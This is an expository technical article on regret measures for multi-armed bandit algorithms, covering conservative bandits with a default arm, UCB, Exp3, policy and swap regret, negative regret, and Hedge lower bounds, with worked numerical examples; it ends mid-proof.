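# Regret in bandit algorithms, and safety measured against a default policy

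## What is a bandit problem, and what does regret compare?

A multi-armed bandit problem is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options whose payoffs the chooser can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must decide which lever to pull with each coin. William Thompson began the study of these problems in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for each new patient while still learning which treatment works. Many current applications involve choosing advertisements, page layouts and prices on the web.

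A bandit algorithm is a rule for making such choices. Researchers usually grade it by its regret, the total reward some comparator would have collected minus the total the algorithm collected. The standard comparator is the best single option. But a hospital or company often already uses an option it knows is acceptable, and it may care at least as much about how far the algorithm falls behind that option.

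### One round at a time

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, set the problem up with such a default among the options. There are K + 1 options, or arms, with numbers from 0 to K, and arm 0 is the default. Play lasts for n rounds (n is the horizon), and every round goes the same way:

1. The learner picks one arm, using whatever it has seen in earlier rounds.
2. That arm pays a reward, for instance 1 if a visitor clicks and 0 if not.
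3. The learner sees this reward and adds it to its total. It does not see what the other arms would have paid.

The learner aims for the largest possible total reward after n rounds. This is hard because it sees only the rewards of the arms it plays. If it always plays arm 1, it never finds out whether arm 2 is better. So at some point it has to explore, which means playing arms that may well be worse than the one it would otherwise have played.

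Wu and colleagues give the example of a fictional company whose engineers have tuned its landing page for years and whose manager suspects that another page would earn more. Their simulations use five arms, where the default has a mean reward of 0.5 a round, arm 1 has 0.6, and arms 2, 3 and 4 have 0.4 each. If these arms were the company's pages, the manager would be right, since arm 1 is better than the default, but the other three alternatives are worse. A learner that knows none of the means and tries an alternative at random gets 0.45 on average, 0.05 less than the default. If it never tries an alternative, it forgoes the extra 0.1 a round that arm 1 gives on average.

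### Where the rewards come from and how much the learner sees

In the stochastic setting, which includes the five-arm example, each arm has a fixed probability distribution, and each play draws an independent reward from it. The learner's statistical task is to estimate a few means that don't change.

The adversarial setting drops that assumption and allows any sequence of rewards. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payoff in every round, possibly with malice. If the learner is deterministic, the owner can simulate it and predict each choice. When the learner is about to play arm 1, the owner lets only arm 2 pay; otherwise, only arm 1 pays. The learner earns nothing in n rounds, while arms 1 and 2 pay n in total, so always playing the better of the two would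 have earned at least n/2. The learner can prevent this by randomising, so that the owner must set the payoffs without knowing which arm will be drawn.

How much the learner sees is separate from how the rewards arise. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives an everyday example of each type of feedback. A news site that shows one headline learns only whether the reader clicked on that headline, which is bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did that day, which is full information. A shop that quotes a price gets feedback between these two extremes. If the customer buys, the shop learns that they would also have bought at any lower price, but not whether they would have bought at a higher one.

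A learner that plays the default for 100 rounds with full information gets 100 observations of every arm without having to play the others, whereas under bandit feedback it learns nothing about the other arms.

### Regret against the best arm

A learner's total reward is hard to judge on its own. A total of 460 over 1,000 rounds is excellent if the best arm's average reward is 0.46 and poor if it is 0.6. Regret is a comparator's total reward minus the learner's total on the same problem. The comparator is usually the best single arm, played in every round. This is true even in the adversarial setting, where no learner could reliably come close to the best sequence of arms.

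For stochastic rewards it is convenient to work with means. Write μᵢ for the mean reward of arm i, μ* for the highest of the means, and Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ for the gap of arm i, the amount by which it falls short of the best. Then

pseudo-regret = nμ* − (sum of the means of the arms played) = sum over all arms of Δᵢ × (number of plays of arm i).

The prefix "pseudo" marks the use of means; realised regret makes the same comparison with the actual payoffs, luck included.

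A crude way to explore is to play the five arms equally often. Over 1,000 rounds each arm gets 200 plays, and the average total is 200 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 460. Playing only arm 1 would have given an average of 600, so the pseudo-regret is 140. Adding up the gaps gives the same figure, since the 200 plays of the default lose an average of 0.1 each (20 in total) and the 600 plays of the three worst arms lose an average of 0.2 each (120 in total).

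After 10,000 rounds of equal play, the pseudo-regret is 1,400. The loss per round is still 0.14 because the explorer doesn't use what it has observed. A learner that does will play the bad arms less and less often, so its total regret will grow more slowly than n, and regret divided by n will tend to zero. This is called sublinear growth, and Wu and colleagues treat it as the minimum requirement because an agent without it is failing to learn. Always playing the default also fails this test. It loses 0.1 per round, which is less than equal play loses, but its regret still grows linearly.

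### Confidence intervals and the UCB rule

To play bad arms less, the learner needs to know how far to trust its averages. An average over m plays of an arm is likely to lie near the arm's true mean, and nearer the larger m is. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, makes this exact. With a confidence radius of

r = √(2 ln n / m)

the average of m rewards lies within r of the true mean except with probability at most 2/n⁴. The range from the average minus r to the average plus r is the confidence interval. Four times as many plays halve its width.

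The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi trace the technique to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins and classify it as "optimism in face of uncertainty", which means acting as if each arm were as good as it could plausibly be given the data. An arm can have a high upper bound because its average reward is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and Slivkins points out that either is a reason to play it.

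To illustrate one round with made-up counts, suppose the five-arm problem has a horizon of 10,000, all rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner has completed 1,000 rounds. Since 2 ln 10,000 is about 18.4, each radius is √(18.4/m).

| Arm | Plays so far | Average reward | Radius | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (default) | 200 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.803 |
| 1 | 460 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.408 | 0.392 | 0.800 |
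| 3 | 110 | 0.382 | 0.409 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 110 | 0.400 | 0.409 | 0.809 |

In round 1,001 the rule plays arm 4, which is one of the three worst arms and gives 0.2 less reward on average than arm 1. Arm 4 has the highest upper bound only because its interval is still wide after 110 plays. If its next two rewards are both 0, its average and radius shrink, its upper bound drops to 0.798, and the rule plays the default next. The learner has already played arm 1, the best arm, more than twice as often as any other, long before it has enough data to identify it as the best. Arm 1's interval still runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and overlaps all the others.

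### How fast regret grows

As long as the confidence intervals contain the true means, UCB stops choosing an inferior arm once that arm's radius falls below half its gap Δ. With the radius above, this takes about 8 ln n / Δ² plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about 8 ln n / Δ, and the total over the inferior arms grows like log n. An arm with a small gap adds more regret because it takes so many plays to rule out.

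In the five-arm example the sum is 8 × (1/0.1 + 3/0.2) × ln n, or 200 ln n. At 10,000 rounds that is about 1,840, which is more than the 1,400 that equal play loses, so the bound does not show that the algorithm does better than equal play. At 100,000 rounds the bound is about 2,300, while equal play loses 14,000, and at a million rounds it is about 2,760, while equal play loses 140,000. The sum is only an upper limit, and later work has considerably reduced its constant with narrower intervals and closer analysis.

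Lai and Robbins proved that any algorithm which does well on every problem of this type must, in the long run, have regret of at least a constant times ln n. In Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's version for 0/1 rewards, the constant is a sum over the inferior arms of each arm's gap divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that arm and the best one. The divergence measures how easily the two can be told apart from samples. For the five means above, the constant is about 12.

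All this holds for gaps that stay fixed while n grows. If the gaps can be anything, 8 ln n / Δ grows without limit as Δ shrinks. But playing an arm with a tiny gap for all n rounds adds only nΔ to the regret. The worst problems lie where these two limits meet, at gaps of roughly √(K/n), and there the regret is about √(Kn). (Counting the default in K or leaving it out doesn't change the order.) Slivkins proves that for every algorithm and every horizon, there is some problem with expected regret of at least that order. In these problems, every arm has a mean reward of 1/2 except one, whose mean is very slightly higher. UCB comes within a factor of about √(ln n) of this lower bound, and MOSS, a refinement of UCB, matches it up to a constant.

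In the worst case, regret is only slightly higher when rewards are adversarial. Exp3, a randomised algorithm that shifts probability towards the arms with better estimated records, keeps its pseudo-regret over n rounds below √(2Kn ln K), where K is the number of all the arms. For five arms and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 400. Regret that grows as √n doubles when the number of rounds quadruples, so the regret per round halves.

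### The same play, scored against the default

None of these rates involves the default, which so far has been just another inferior arm. Regret can also be measured against the default, as the default's total reward minus the learner's. Over 1,000 rounds of playing each arm equally often, the regret to the default is 500 − 460 = 40, while the regret to the best arm is 140.

The difference of 100 is the horizon times the default's gap, 1,000 × 0.1, and it does not depend on how the learner played. Subtracting the learner's total in means from nμ₀ gives the same result as subtracting it from nμ* and then taking off n(μ* − μ₀). Hence, for any learner in the stochastic setting,

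regret to the default = pseudo-regret − nΔ₀.

For a given problem and horizon, pseudo-regret and regret to the default differ by a constant, so they rank algorithms in the same order. Zero pseudo-regret requires playing only best arms, while zero regret to the default requires only doing as well as if nobody had experimented. In the example, that second standard is lower by 0.1 for every round played.

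At the start, the learner does not know the size of that allowance. If the default is the best arm, Δ₀ is zero, the two scores are equal, and every play of a worse arm counts as a loss on both.

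## Which definitions of regret are in use, and what does each one capture?

Researchers use "regret" for at least six quantities, which differ in the comparator and in whether the totals are actual payoffs or averages.

### Realised, expected and pseudo-regret

Let xₜ(i) be the reward that arm i would pay in round t, and let aₜ be the arm that the learner plays in that round. Over n rounds, arm i would have paid Gᵢ = Σₜ xₜ(i) in total, and the learner collects L = Σₜ xₜ(aₜ). Write E for an average over all the luck, both in the payoffs and in the learner's choices. Then

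realised regret = maxᵢ Gᵢ − L

expected regret = E[maxᵢ Gᵢ] − E[L]

pseudo-regret = maxᵢ E[Gᵢ] − E[L].

Expected regret and pseudo-regret differ only in the order of averaging and taking the maximum. Expected regret compares the algorithm with whichever arm turned out best in each run, which can vary between runs, while pseudo-regret always compares it with the arm that has the best average.

For stochastic rewards, pseudo-regret is still a sum of gaps times plays, but with average counts. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives this from the fact that once the learner has picked arm i, the payoff averages μᵢ, whatever happened before. With Nᵢ for the number of times the learner plays arm i,

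pseudo-regret = Σᵢ Δᵢ E[Nᵢ].

Some papers, including Wu and colleagues', calculate regret for each run by using the actual counts Nᵢ instead of their averages. An average over runs can hide a rare large loss. Suppose a learner gets stuck on an arm with a gap of 0.2 in one run out of 100 and plays the best arm throughout the other 99. Over 10,000 rounds, its pseudo-regret averages 20 but is 2,000 in the bad run. A high-probability bound on the per-run figure covers this risk, and because the figure uses mean payoffs, noise in the payoffs does not dominate it.

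Averaged pseudo-regret is never larger than expected regret. For any arm j, the largest total in every run is at least Gⱼ, so the average of the largest total is at least E[Gⱼ]. This includes the arm with the highest average, so E[maxᵢ Gᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ E[Gᵢ]. Subtracting E[L] from both sides finishes the proof. In a stochastic problem, the difference between the two quantities does not involve L, so it is the same for every learner. If an adversary fixes all the rewards in advance, the Gᵢ are not random and the two quantities are equal.

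### Two fair coins

Suppose two arms each independently pay 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. Both arms have the same mean, so every learner has a pseudo-regret of 0, which seems right because there is nothing to learn. But the expected regret is already ¼ after one round, because the better of the two payoffs is 1 with probability ¾, while any learner averages ½.

For n rounds, it helps to write the larger total as

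max(G₁, G₂) = (G₁ + G₂)/2 + |G₁ − G₂|/2.

The first part averages n/2, and so does every learner's total. The expected regret is therefore half the average of |G₁ − G₂|. Each total has variance n/4, so their difference has variance n/2, and for large n it is close to normally distributed. The absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero averages √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which in this case is √(n/π). Hence

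expected regret ≈ ½√(n/π),

or 28 at n = 10,000. A learner that plays coin 1 throughout has no realised regret in about half of all runs. In the other half it falls short by 56 on average, merely because coin 2 happened to come up heads more often.

Seldin explains that with K coins, regret arises because the comparator gets K tries at a sequence of n tosses and keeps the best one, while the learner gets one try. He puts the expected regret at about √(½ n ln K), an approximation for large K that gives about twice the true value for two coins.

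Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi choose pseudo-regret for stochastic rewards because chance alone moves the total rewards by about √n over n rounds. In general, therefore, no bound on expected regret can be of lower order than √n, whereas UCB keeps pseudo-regret to order ln n.

The difference is large only when arms are nearly tied. In the earlier example of five arms with means of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, expected regret exceeds pseudo-regret by about 0.25 after 100 rounds and by less than 0.001 after 1,000. Over 1,000 rounds, arm 1's total reward exceeds the default's by 100 on average, about 4.5 standard deviations, so luck almost never reverses their order. But a company whose engineers have tuned the default for years may well face near-ties.

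Wu and colleagues define regret with the best realised total and state that regret and pseudo-regret are "equal in expectation". The two coins are a counterexample, since their expected regret is 28 and their pseudo-regret is 0. The statement is true if regret is measured against the total of the arm with the best mean, which averages nμ*. Boone (2023), in *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits*, uses that average and defines regret as nμ* minus the learner's actual total. For the two coins, his version averages 0 but has a standard deviation of 50 at n = 10,000. The error does not affect Wu and colleagues' high-probability bounds for stochastic rewards, which are bounds on pseudo-regret.

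### A comparator that may switch arms

Suppose arm 1 has a mean of 0.8 for 500 rounds and 0.2 for the next 500, and arm 2 has the reverse. Either arm, played throughout, averages 500 in total. A learner that never leaves arm 1 therefore has a pseudo-regret of 0, although one switch at the right moment would have raised its average total to 800. Dynamic regret counts the missing 300. With μₜ(i) for the mean of arm i in round t,

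dynamic regret = Σₜ [maxᵢ μₜ(i) − μₜ(aₜ)].

Dynamic regret measures how much the learner lost by not keeping up with changes. How small it can be depends on S, the number of times the best arm changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, prove a bound of about √(Kn(S + 1)) for K arms and n rounds, up to logarithmic factors, using an algorithm that does not need to know S. The algorithm keeps a list of arms that could still be the best and mostly plays those, but it occasionally retries a rejected arm in case that arm has improved. Once it has ruled out every arm on the list, it restarts.

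Most earlier bounds grew with the number of changes in any arm's rewards. That number can be much larger than S, because a bad arm can get better or worse many times without becoming the best arm.

Arbitrary rewards have no means, so there the comparator is a sequence of arms y₁, …, yₙ, scored by its actual rewards:

shifting regret = max Σₜ xₜ(yₜ) − L, over all sequences with at most s switches.

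The limit on switches is essential. With the two coins, a comparator that could switch in every round would receive a reward of 1 whenever either coin produced one. Its total reward would average ¾n, and every learner's regret against it would average n/4.

### An environment that reacts

All of these formulas hold the rewards fixed when they replace the learner's choice with another arm. That is wrong for a shop whose customers remember last week's price, because more of them might have come back if the shop had always charged less.

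Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the reward in round t depend on everything the learner has played so far, xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). Ordinary regret then compares the learner with xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, i), which is what arm i would pay in round t after the learner's own past choices. No one could actually collect the sum of these rewards, because playing i all along would have produced a different past. Policy regret uses the rewards that would really have followed:

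policy regret = maxᵢ Σₜ xₜ(i, …, i) − E[L].

Arora and colleagues show how far ordinary regret and policy regret can differ, using an environment in which only the first move matters. Their example uses losses, which are converted to rewards here. The learner plays arm j first with probability p, and every arm gives a reward of 1 in the first round. If the learner played j first, every arm gives 0 in all later rounds; otherwise, every arm gives 1. Ordinary regret is zero because all arms give the same reward within any one round. But always playing an arm other than j would have given a total reward of n, while this learner has a probability p of having received only 1, so its policy regret is p(n − 1).

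For a learner that picks its first arm at random from five, this comes to about 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Every learner picks some first arm with probability at least one over the number of arms, and an environment can be designed to penalize that choice. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment.

An algorithm could even exploit the flaw in ordinary regret. Suppose playing a certain arm makes every arm give a reward of 0 in the next round. A learner that keeps playing it collects almost no reward, but ordinary regret credits every comparator with almost none either, so the regret stays constant. Arora and colleagues comment that such an algorithm "is merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

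Sublinear policy regret is possible if the rewards depend only on the current choice and the m before it. A penalty for switching arms is an example with m = 1. The learner plays one arm for a block of about n^(1/3) rounds and treats the block's average reward as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a block, the rewards depend on that arm alone, so they match what the learner would have received by always playing it. If Exp3 chooses the arm for each block, policy regret grows no faster than n^(2/3), while Exp3's ordinary regret grows no faster than √n (up to a factor for the number of arms).

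According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also find it ambiguous in that case, but they see a use for it in game theory. In an equilibrium, a player cannot gain by behaving differently if the opponent does not react, and ordinary regret is defined under the same assumption.

### Replacing each arm separately

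Suppose that arm 1 pays 1 in every odd round, arm 3 pays 1 in every even round, and neither pays otherwise. Arm 2 never pays. A learner that plays arm 1 in odd rounds and arm 2 in even rounds earns 500 in 1,000 rounds. No single arm would have earned more, so the learner's regret is 0. But if it had played arm 3 every time it played arm 2, it would have earned 1,000.

Swap regret picks up this kind of mistake. Let φ be a rule that assigns each arm a replacement, which may be the arm itself. Then

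swap regret = max over all φ of Σₜ [xₜ(φ(aₜ)) − xₜ(aₜ)].

In the example it is 500. Internal regret is a narrower version in which φ may replace only one arm.

*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) explains that interest in swap regret comes mainly from game theory. If every player in a repeated game has sublinear external regret (the field's usual name for regret against the best single action), the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action. But a player's recommended action can contain information about what the others are about to do, and the player might gain by using it. If every player has sublinear swap regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deviating even with that information.

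Low swap regret is the stronger guarantee, and it takes longer to reach. With full information and N actions, a learner can get external regret below ε per round in about (ln N)/ε² rounds. Earlier algorithms for swap regret needed about N times as many. Leaving constants aside, for 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1 that is roughly 700 rounds against 700,000. For a fixed ε, Dagan and colleagues reduce the dependence on N to a power of log N, provided the learner may play a probability distribution over actions in each round rather than a single action. However, the number of rounds grows exponentially in 1/ε. Under bandit feedback, the difference between the two kinds of regret largely disappears. External regret already takes on the order of N rounds, and for fixed ε the bandit algorithm of Dagan and colleagues controls swap regret in about N rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

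Arora and colleagues give a general formula for regret that takes the maximum over a chosen set of replacement rules. The set of all rules gives swap regret. The set of rules that replace every action with one fixed arm gives regret to the best arm. If the only rule is "play the default instead", the formula gives regret to the default. Adding rules cannot lower the maximum, so on the same run swap regret is at least as large as regret to the best arm, which is at least as large as regret to the default.

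### An average over a prior

A guarantee on regret normally has to hold for every problem of a certain type, however unlikely. Bayesian regret instead weights the problems by their prior probability. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, nature draws the parameters of the reward distributions from a known prior, and the regret is an average over that draw as well:

Bayesian regret = Σ over problems ν of (prior probability of ν) × (pseudo-regret on ν),

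with an integral in place of the sum if the prior is continuous.

Suppose a company believes a new page has a 10% chance of being better than the default by 0.1 a round and a 90% chance of being worse by 0.1. Over 1,000 rounds, the wrong choice has a regret of 100, so the Bayesian regret is 10 for always playing the default and 90 for always playing the new page. The worst-case regret is 100 for both. Someone who runs many such experiments, and whose prior fits them, will care about Bayesian regret because it is the average over those experiments. If the prior is wrong, a rule with low Bayesian regret can still have high regret on average.

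### Adding a constant to every reward

If every arm's reward rises by c in every round, the learner's total rises by nc, as does the total of any comparator that plays one arm a round, so all the regrets above stay the same. For example, playing the five arms equally for 1,000 rounds gives a pseudo-regret of 140, and it still does if every arm's mean rises by 100, which takes the default's from 0.5 to 100.5.

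Regret therefore doesn't measure whether the results are good in absolute terms. If every treatment in a trial harms the patients, always giving the least harmful one still has zero pseudo-regret. Unlike regret, a rule that limits losses to a fraction of the default's reward depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Equal play averages 460 where the default averages 500, a shortfall of 8%. Adding 1 to every reward raises the averages to 1,460 and 1,500, and the shortfall drops to 2.7%.

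The constant may also vary from round to round, which explains the odd result in Arora and colleagues' example. The first move in that example raises or lowers the rewards of all arms by the same amount. Ordinary regret cancels this shift, but policy regret counts it because its comparator would have made a different first move.

### Luck, and what the learner can compute

Luck affects realised regret through both the payoffs and the learner's choices. It affects the pseudo-regret of a single run only through the choices, but the effect can still be large, because a few bad early rewards may lead the learner to neglect the best arm for a long time.

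Under bandit feedback, a learner cannot calculate its realised regret because it never observes the rewards the other arms would have given. The table shows what each measure requires.

| Measure | What the learner needs to know | With full information | With bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised regret | Every arm's payoffs | Exact | Estimate only |
| Pseudo-regret | Every arm's mean | Estimate only | Estimate only |
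| Dynamic regret | The best mean in each round | Estimate, if changes are rare | Estimate, if changes are rare and the learner keeps exploring |
| Policy regret | Payoffs after choices it did not make | Not in general | Not in general |
| Swap regret | Every arm's payoffs | Exact | Estimate only |
| Bayesian regret | The prior and its own algorithm | Before play starts | Before play starts |

Regret to the default is easier to estimate because, after years of use, a company knows its default's mean payoff μ₀ well. Wu and colleagues design their first algorithm for this case. Even under bandit feedback, the company can subtract the learner's actual total from nμ₀, though the result still includes random variation in the learner's payoffs.

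### When the losses fall

Each of these measures is a single total, so it doesn't show when the regret was incurred. A learner that plays an arm with a gap of 0.1 for 200 rounds in a row has a pseudo-regret of 20, and so does one that spreads those 200 plays evenly over 10,000 rounds.

Boone shows this difference between two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's mean, draws one value from each and plays the arm with the highest draw. The pseudo-regret of both algorithms grows only as ln n. Boone plots a typical single run of each on two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.85 and 0.8. The pseudo-regret of UCB rises in bumps because UCB returns to the worse arm and plays it several times in a row. The curve for Thompson sampling is smooth, with isolated plays of the worse arm.

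To measure the bumps, he takes the worst pseudo-regret in any window of w rounds, as the window moves ever further into the future:

sliding regret = lim sup as t → ∞ of [wμ* − (sum of the means of the arms played in rounds t + 1 to t + w)].

With two arms, any algorithm whose regret is sublinear on every problem has a sliding regret between Δ and wΔ, where Δ is the gap between the arms' mean rewards and w is the window length in rounds. Boone proves that Thompson sampling attains the lower bound and UCB attains the upper bound. For the arms in his plot and a window of 100 rounds, these bounds are 0.05 and 5.

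UCB plays the worse arm in streaks because a reward of 1 raises that arm's average by more than its confidence radius shrinks, so its upper bound rises and UCB plays it again. In the long run, each time UCB returns to the 0.8 arm, it has a chance of at least about 0.8^w of staying there for w rounds, which is 11% for ten rounds but only about two in ten billion for 100. The maximum of 5 is therefore correct as a limit but may be a poor guide to any run of realistic length, and Boone himself mentions the monkey that eventually types Shakespeare.

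He therefore also calculates the expected regret over a window that begins when the learner switches from the better arm to the worse one. For Thompson sampling this is Δ in the limit, the regret from a single play of the worse arm. UCB tends to stay on the worse arm until the average reward since the switch drops to the midpoint between the two arms' means. The time this takes gives a lower bound on UCB's regret, and in simulations with means of 0.9 and 0.8 the actual regret came close to this bound.

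In a clinical trial, a bump means that several patients in a row get the drug that already looks worse. Boone considers this unfair, and adds that a patient who knew about a recent streak could wait for it to end. But his measures describe behaviour late in a run, so they do not cover the first rounds, when the learner has the least data about its arms.

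## When is regret negative, and can that happen early

Regret is negative when the learner has collected more reward than its comparator. Whether and how soon this can happen depends mostly on the comparator.

### Fixed means

If the arms' means never change, pseudo-regret cannot be negative. It is the sum over arms of each arm's gap times the number of times that arm was played, and neither factor can be below zero. It also cannot fall from one round to the next, because every round adds the gap of the arm played. If exploring has brought a learner's pseudo-regret to 35, the learner can keep it there by playing only the best arm, but cannot reduce it.

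Expected regret is at least as large as pseudo-regret, so no learner beats the best arm on average, though it may in a single run. Suppose a learner plays the first of two fair coins in odd rounds and the second in even rounds. It finishes ahead of coin 1 if coin 2 gave more reward than coin 1 in the even rounds, and ahead of coin 2 if coin 1 gave more reward than coin 2 in the odd rounds. These events are independent, and in a long run each has a probability just under ½. The learner therefore has negative realised regret in almost a quarter of all runs, although its average regret across runs of 10,000 rounds is +28.

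Even pseudo-regret can be negative when the means change. In the earlier example, where two arms swap means halfway through, a learner that switches at the right moment has an expected total reward of 800. Playing either arm throughout gives 500, so the learner's pseudo-regret is −300.

### The best arm so far

Realised regret can be recalculated after every round by comparing the learner's total reward with that of the arm whose total is highest so far. In round 1 it cannot be negative, because the learner's reward came from one of the arms and so cannot exceed the highest reward among them.

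Regret can be negative as early as round 2. Suppose coin 1 pays 1 only in the first round and coin 2 pays 1 only in the second. A learner that plays them in that order earns 2, while playing either coin in both rounds would earn 1. With fair coins, this happens in one run out of 16.

Regret can be negative only if the learner has switched arms. If it has played only one arm, its total reward equals that arm's total, which is at most the best arm's total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner ties with arm i in each round it plays arm i and gains at most 1 on it in each other round. Its lead over arm i is therefore at most the number of rounds it played other arms. Its lead over the best arm is no larger than its lead over any other arm, so it is at most the number of rounds the learner spent away from its most-played arm.

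Regret against an arm chosen in advance can be negative from round 1, because that arm may give a reward of 0 while the learner's arm gives 1. Regret against the arm that turns out best at the horizon can also be negative from round 1, although nobody can identify that arm then. Before the horizon, this arm's total reward is at most that of the best arm so far, so regret against it is at most the regret against the best arm so far. The two regrets are equal at the horizon.

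### One sequence of 100 rounds

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 40 rounds and 0 afterwards, while arm B gives 0 for the first 40 rounds and 1 in each of the last 60. The learner starts on A and switches to B after round 50, ten rounds late.

| After round | A's total | B's total | Learner's total | Regret to B | Regret to the best arm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
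| 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | −30 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 | −30 | −10 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 70 | −30 | −30 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 90 | −30 | −30 |

B is the best arm over the full 100 rounds, and regret to B is lowest at round 40, when it is −40. Up to then, the learner has played only the arm that was giving rewards, so its total is no higher than that of the best arm so far. Its regret to B is negative because B gave no rewards in those rounds.

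In the ten late rounds, the learner earned 10 less than B and the same as A, which also gave no reward by then. Between rounds 50 and 80, the learner's lead over A, still the best arm so far, grows by 1 a round. B then becomes the best arm, and the lead stays at 30 because B and the learner now earn the same. So regret to the best arm so far turns negative only in round 51, when the learner collects its first reward after switching.

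### A comparator that chooses anew in every round

A comparator that always picked the arm with the reward would finish with 100, and the learner's regret against it would be 10, one for each late round. This regret is never negative, because no arm gives a higher reward than the best arm in the same round. Dynamic regret makes the same comparison using mean rewards.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, use a comparator that knows less. Before each round, an oracle sees all past rewards of all the arms, including those the learner did not play, and picks the arm with the highest expected reward given that record. The regret to this oracle is

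Σₜ E[maxᵢ E(xₜ(i) | all rewards before round t) − xₜ(aₜ)],

and it is never negative. The learner's own observations are part of the oracle's record, so on average no choice based on them can do better than the oracle's. In a single run the learner can still be luckier. With two fair coins the oracle can only guess, and a learner that guesses independently finishes ahead of it in nearly half of all long runs.

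In an example from the same paper, regret depends on what information the comparator has. One coin pays with probability 0.99. A second coin is equally likely to be one that always pays or one that never pays, and each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a fresh draw. A comparator given the second coin's current type would average 0.995 a round. The oracle has only past results, and the second coin has probably been replaced since the last round, so the oracle always chooses the first coin and averages 0.99. A learner that does the same has zero regret relative to the oracle but loses 0.005 a round relative to the first comparator, and no learner could avoid that loss.

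### Hedge with a constant learning rate

The learner in the 100-round example was 30 ahead of the best arm because it switched arms once, at nearly the right time. There are theorems about whether standard algorithms can do anything similar with full information.

Hedge keeps a running total Gᵢ for each of K arms and spreads its play in proportion to exponentials of these totals:

p(i) = exp(ηGᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηGⱼ).

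The learning rate η determines how heavily Hedge weights the leading arm. At η = 0.22, with two arms, a lead of 10 gives the leading arm 90% of the weight. Hedge's reward in a round is the weighted average of the arms' rewards, which equals its expected reward if it drew one arm using the weights as probabilities.

Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms known as "follow the regularised leader" (FTRL). The simplest way to use past totals is to put all the weight on the arm with the highest one, but an adversary can exploit the abrupt switches this causes. FTRL adds a term, the regulariser, that rewards spreading the weight. In Hedge's case the term is the entropy H(p) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i), which is 0 when one arm has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln K, when the weights are equal. The distribution that maximises

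Σ p(i)Gᵢ + H(p)/η

is exactly Hedge's. Other regularisers give other algorithms.

Gofer and Mansour (2016), in *Lower Bounds on Individual Sequence Regret*, prove that FTRL with a constant learning rate never has negative regret to the best arm, on any sequence of rewards. (They work with losses, but subtracting each loss from 1 turns it into a reward without changing the regret.)

The 100-round sequence shows why. Hedge's weight on A depends only on how far A is ahead, and A's lead climbs to 40 and then falls back to 0 at round 80. When the lead is 10, Hedge has 90% of its weight on A, so it earns 0.9 on the way up, when A yields the reward, and 0.1 on the way down, when B does. Hedge earns 1 in total over those two rounds, the same as either arm yields. This holds for every lead from 1 to 39, whatever the learning rate, so Hedge cannot gain from the change. At round 80 it has earned 39.5,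 while each arm has yielded 40. At round 100 its regret is +3.8, compared with −30 for the learner that switched outright.

Hedge's regret to B, by contrast, is −36.6 at round 40, because Hedge has earned 36.6 and B has earned nothing. The theorem applies after every round, but only to regret to the arm that is best at that point.

Gofer and Mansour also show that, among learners whose weights are a continuous function of the arms' totals, regret is non-negative on every sequence exactly when the weights are the gradient of a potential function of the right curvature. Part of the proof uses sequences that return every arm's total to its starting value, which is possible if some rewards are negative. No arm has a net gain over such a loop, so a learner with non-negative regret can't have one either. In the limit of very small steps, running the loop backwards reverses the sign of the learner's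 gain, and this reversed gain can't be positive either. The learner's gain around every loop must therefore be zero, which implies that the weights are a gradient.

Their main theorem shows that if a learning rate guarantees low regret in the worst case, regret must be clearly positive at some point on every sequence with enough variation. When there are two arms and exactly one gives a reward of 1 in each round, Hedge with their chosen learning rate has a regret of at least 0.195√n at some point in n rounds. For 100 rounds, that learning rate is the 0.22 used above, and this lower bound is about 2.

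### A falling learning rate

The best constant rate depends on the horizon, which the learner may not know. A common remedy is to lower the rate as play goes on, for instance to 2√(ln K/(t + 1)) after t rounds. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, show that Hedge can then beat the best arm, but not by much. For rewards between 0 and 1, at every horizon and on every sequence,

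−½√(n ln K) ≤ regret ≤ √(n ln K).

The upper limit is an older result, and the lower limit is the paper's own. For five arms and 10,000 rounds, the limits are −63 and 127.

To prove the lower limit, let Sₜ be the maximum of Σ p(i)Gᵢ + H(p)/ηₜ over all distributions p after t rounds.

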